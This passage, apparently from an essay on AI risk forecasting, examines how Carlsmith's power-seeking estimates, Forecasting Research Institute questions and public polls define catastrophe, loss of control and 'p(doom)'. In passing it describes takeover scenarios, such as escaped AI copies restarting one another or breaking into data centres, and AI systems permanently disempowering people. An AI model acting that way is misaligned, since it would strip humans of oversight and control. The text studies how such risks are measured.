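5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the first five probabilities gives a 5.4 percent chance of disempowerment, and multiplying all six gives a 5.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The two figures are close because Carlsmith thought almost any such disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Someone who accepted the first five probabilities but thought half of these takeovers would be benign would put the chance of catastrophe at 2.7 percent. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

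This calculation excludes the human seizure and drift, since neither involves a misaligned AI system seeking power. That is reasonable in a report on power-seeking AI, but it means Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate doesn't cover everything that could go permanently wrong.

### When someone has to settle the forecast

Forecasters need questions that will eventually have a yes-or-no answer, and one way to write them is to set a number of deaths. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10 percent of the world's population, or about 800 million people, according to a Bloomberg article that the Greek site Insider.gr carried that September.

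Another question relies on an index from the Economist Intelligence Unit that rates countries' political systems. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. The table applies both questions to the five invented cases.

| Case | Does AI kill 10% of people? | Do two more large democracies become authoritarian? |
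|---|---|---|
| Costly recovery | Only if the copies or the shutdown kill that many | No |
| Divided AIs | Only if their conflicts kill that many | Unclear, since the index rates human governments |
| Drift | No | Probably not, since elections stay honest |
| Human seizure | Only if the leader uses AI to kill that many | Yes |
| Benign takeover | No | Unclear, for the same reason as with divided AIs |

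The question about deaths misses the human seizure and the benign takeover unless huge numbers of people die. Yet the answer might be yes if a network shutdown stopped the escaped copies but killed 800 million people, even though people had regained control. The question about democracies covers the human seizure, but the answer would also be yes after two unconnected coups that voters later reversed.

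A lower threshold makes catastrophe seem much more likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used thresholds such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on that scale within five years. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than 100 billion dollars of damage, so these estimates are weak evidence about the chance that humanity permanently loses power.

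Questions about what AI systems can do are also hard to interpret. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study couldn't tell whether one of its criteria required only that copies of an AI system could restart one another after a shutdown, or that a system could break into secured private computing clusters. The difference matters in the case of costly recovery, because copies that can restart one another are a nuisance, but copies that can break into any data centre may be impossible to remove. Under either reading, a system could meet the criterion while governments could still stop it.

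If no event would clearly settle a question, forecasters can predict what a panel of experts will eventually say. The institute did this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. *Introducing LEAP* explains that the institute first reported this figure as if it were an ordinary probability, then changed the wording after criticism. The figure could mean that everyone expected 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid", or that they saw a 23 percent chance that the whole panel would choose it. A forecast that 23 percent of experts will say humanity has lost control would be ambiguous in the same way.

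### What a difference in wording can show

When two groups answer differently worded questions, the wording is only one possible reason their answers differ. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, which added the word "unimpeded". The mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2 percent in 2023. Nobody can say how much the new wording contributed, because the surveys differed in other ways too. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger and picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years since the earlier survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges all of these differences.

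Asking the same people both questions removes most of these problems. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that people would become unable to control AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). So the definition changes the answer for at least 10 percent of those polled, who thought a loss of control was likely but the destruction of humanity was not. The poll doesn't show whether they expected people to regain control, or how they would feel if people never did.

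A better survey would ask each person to divide 100 points among outcomes that can't overlap. Suppose someone gives 4 points to AI killing everyone, 6 to AI systems ruling permanently over survivors, 5 to a few people ruling permanently with AI, 5 to permanent drift, and 80 to everything else. This person's "p(doom)" is 4 percent if doom means extinction, 10 percent if it also includes rule by AI systems, and 20 percent if it means most people lose power for good.

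The surveyors could also ask a second, randomly chosen group only the general question of how likely most people are to lose power for good. If that group averaged 12 percent and the people who divided up the points averaged 20, the 8-point gap would come from how the surveyors asked, because both groups would have estimated the same thing.
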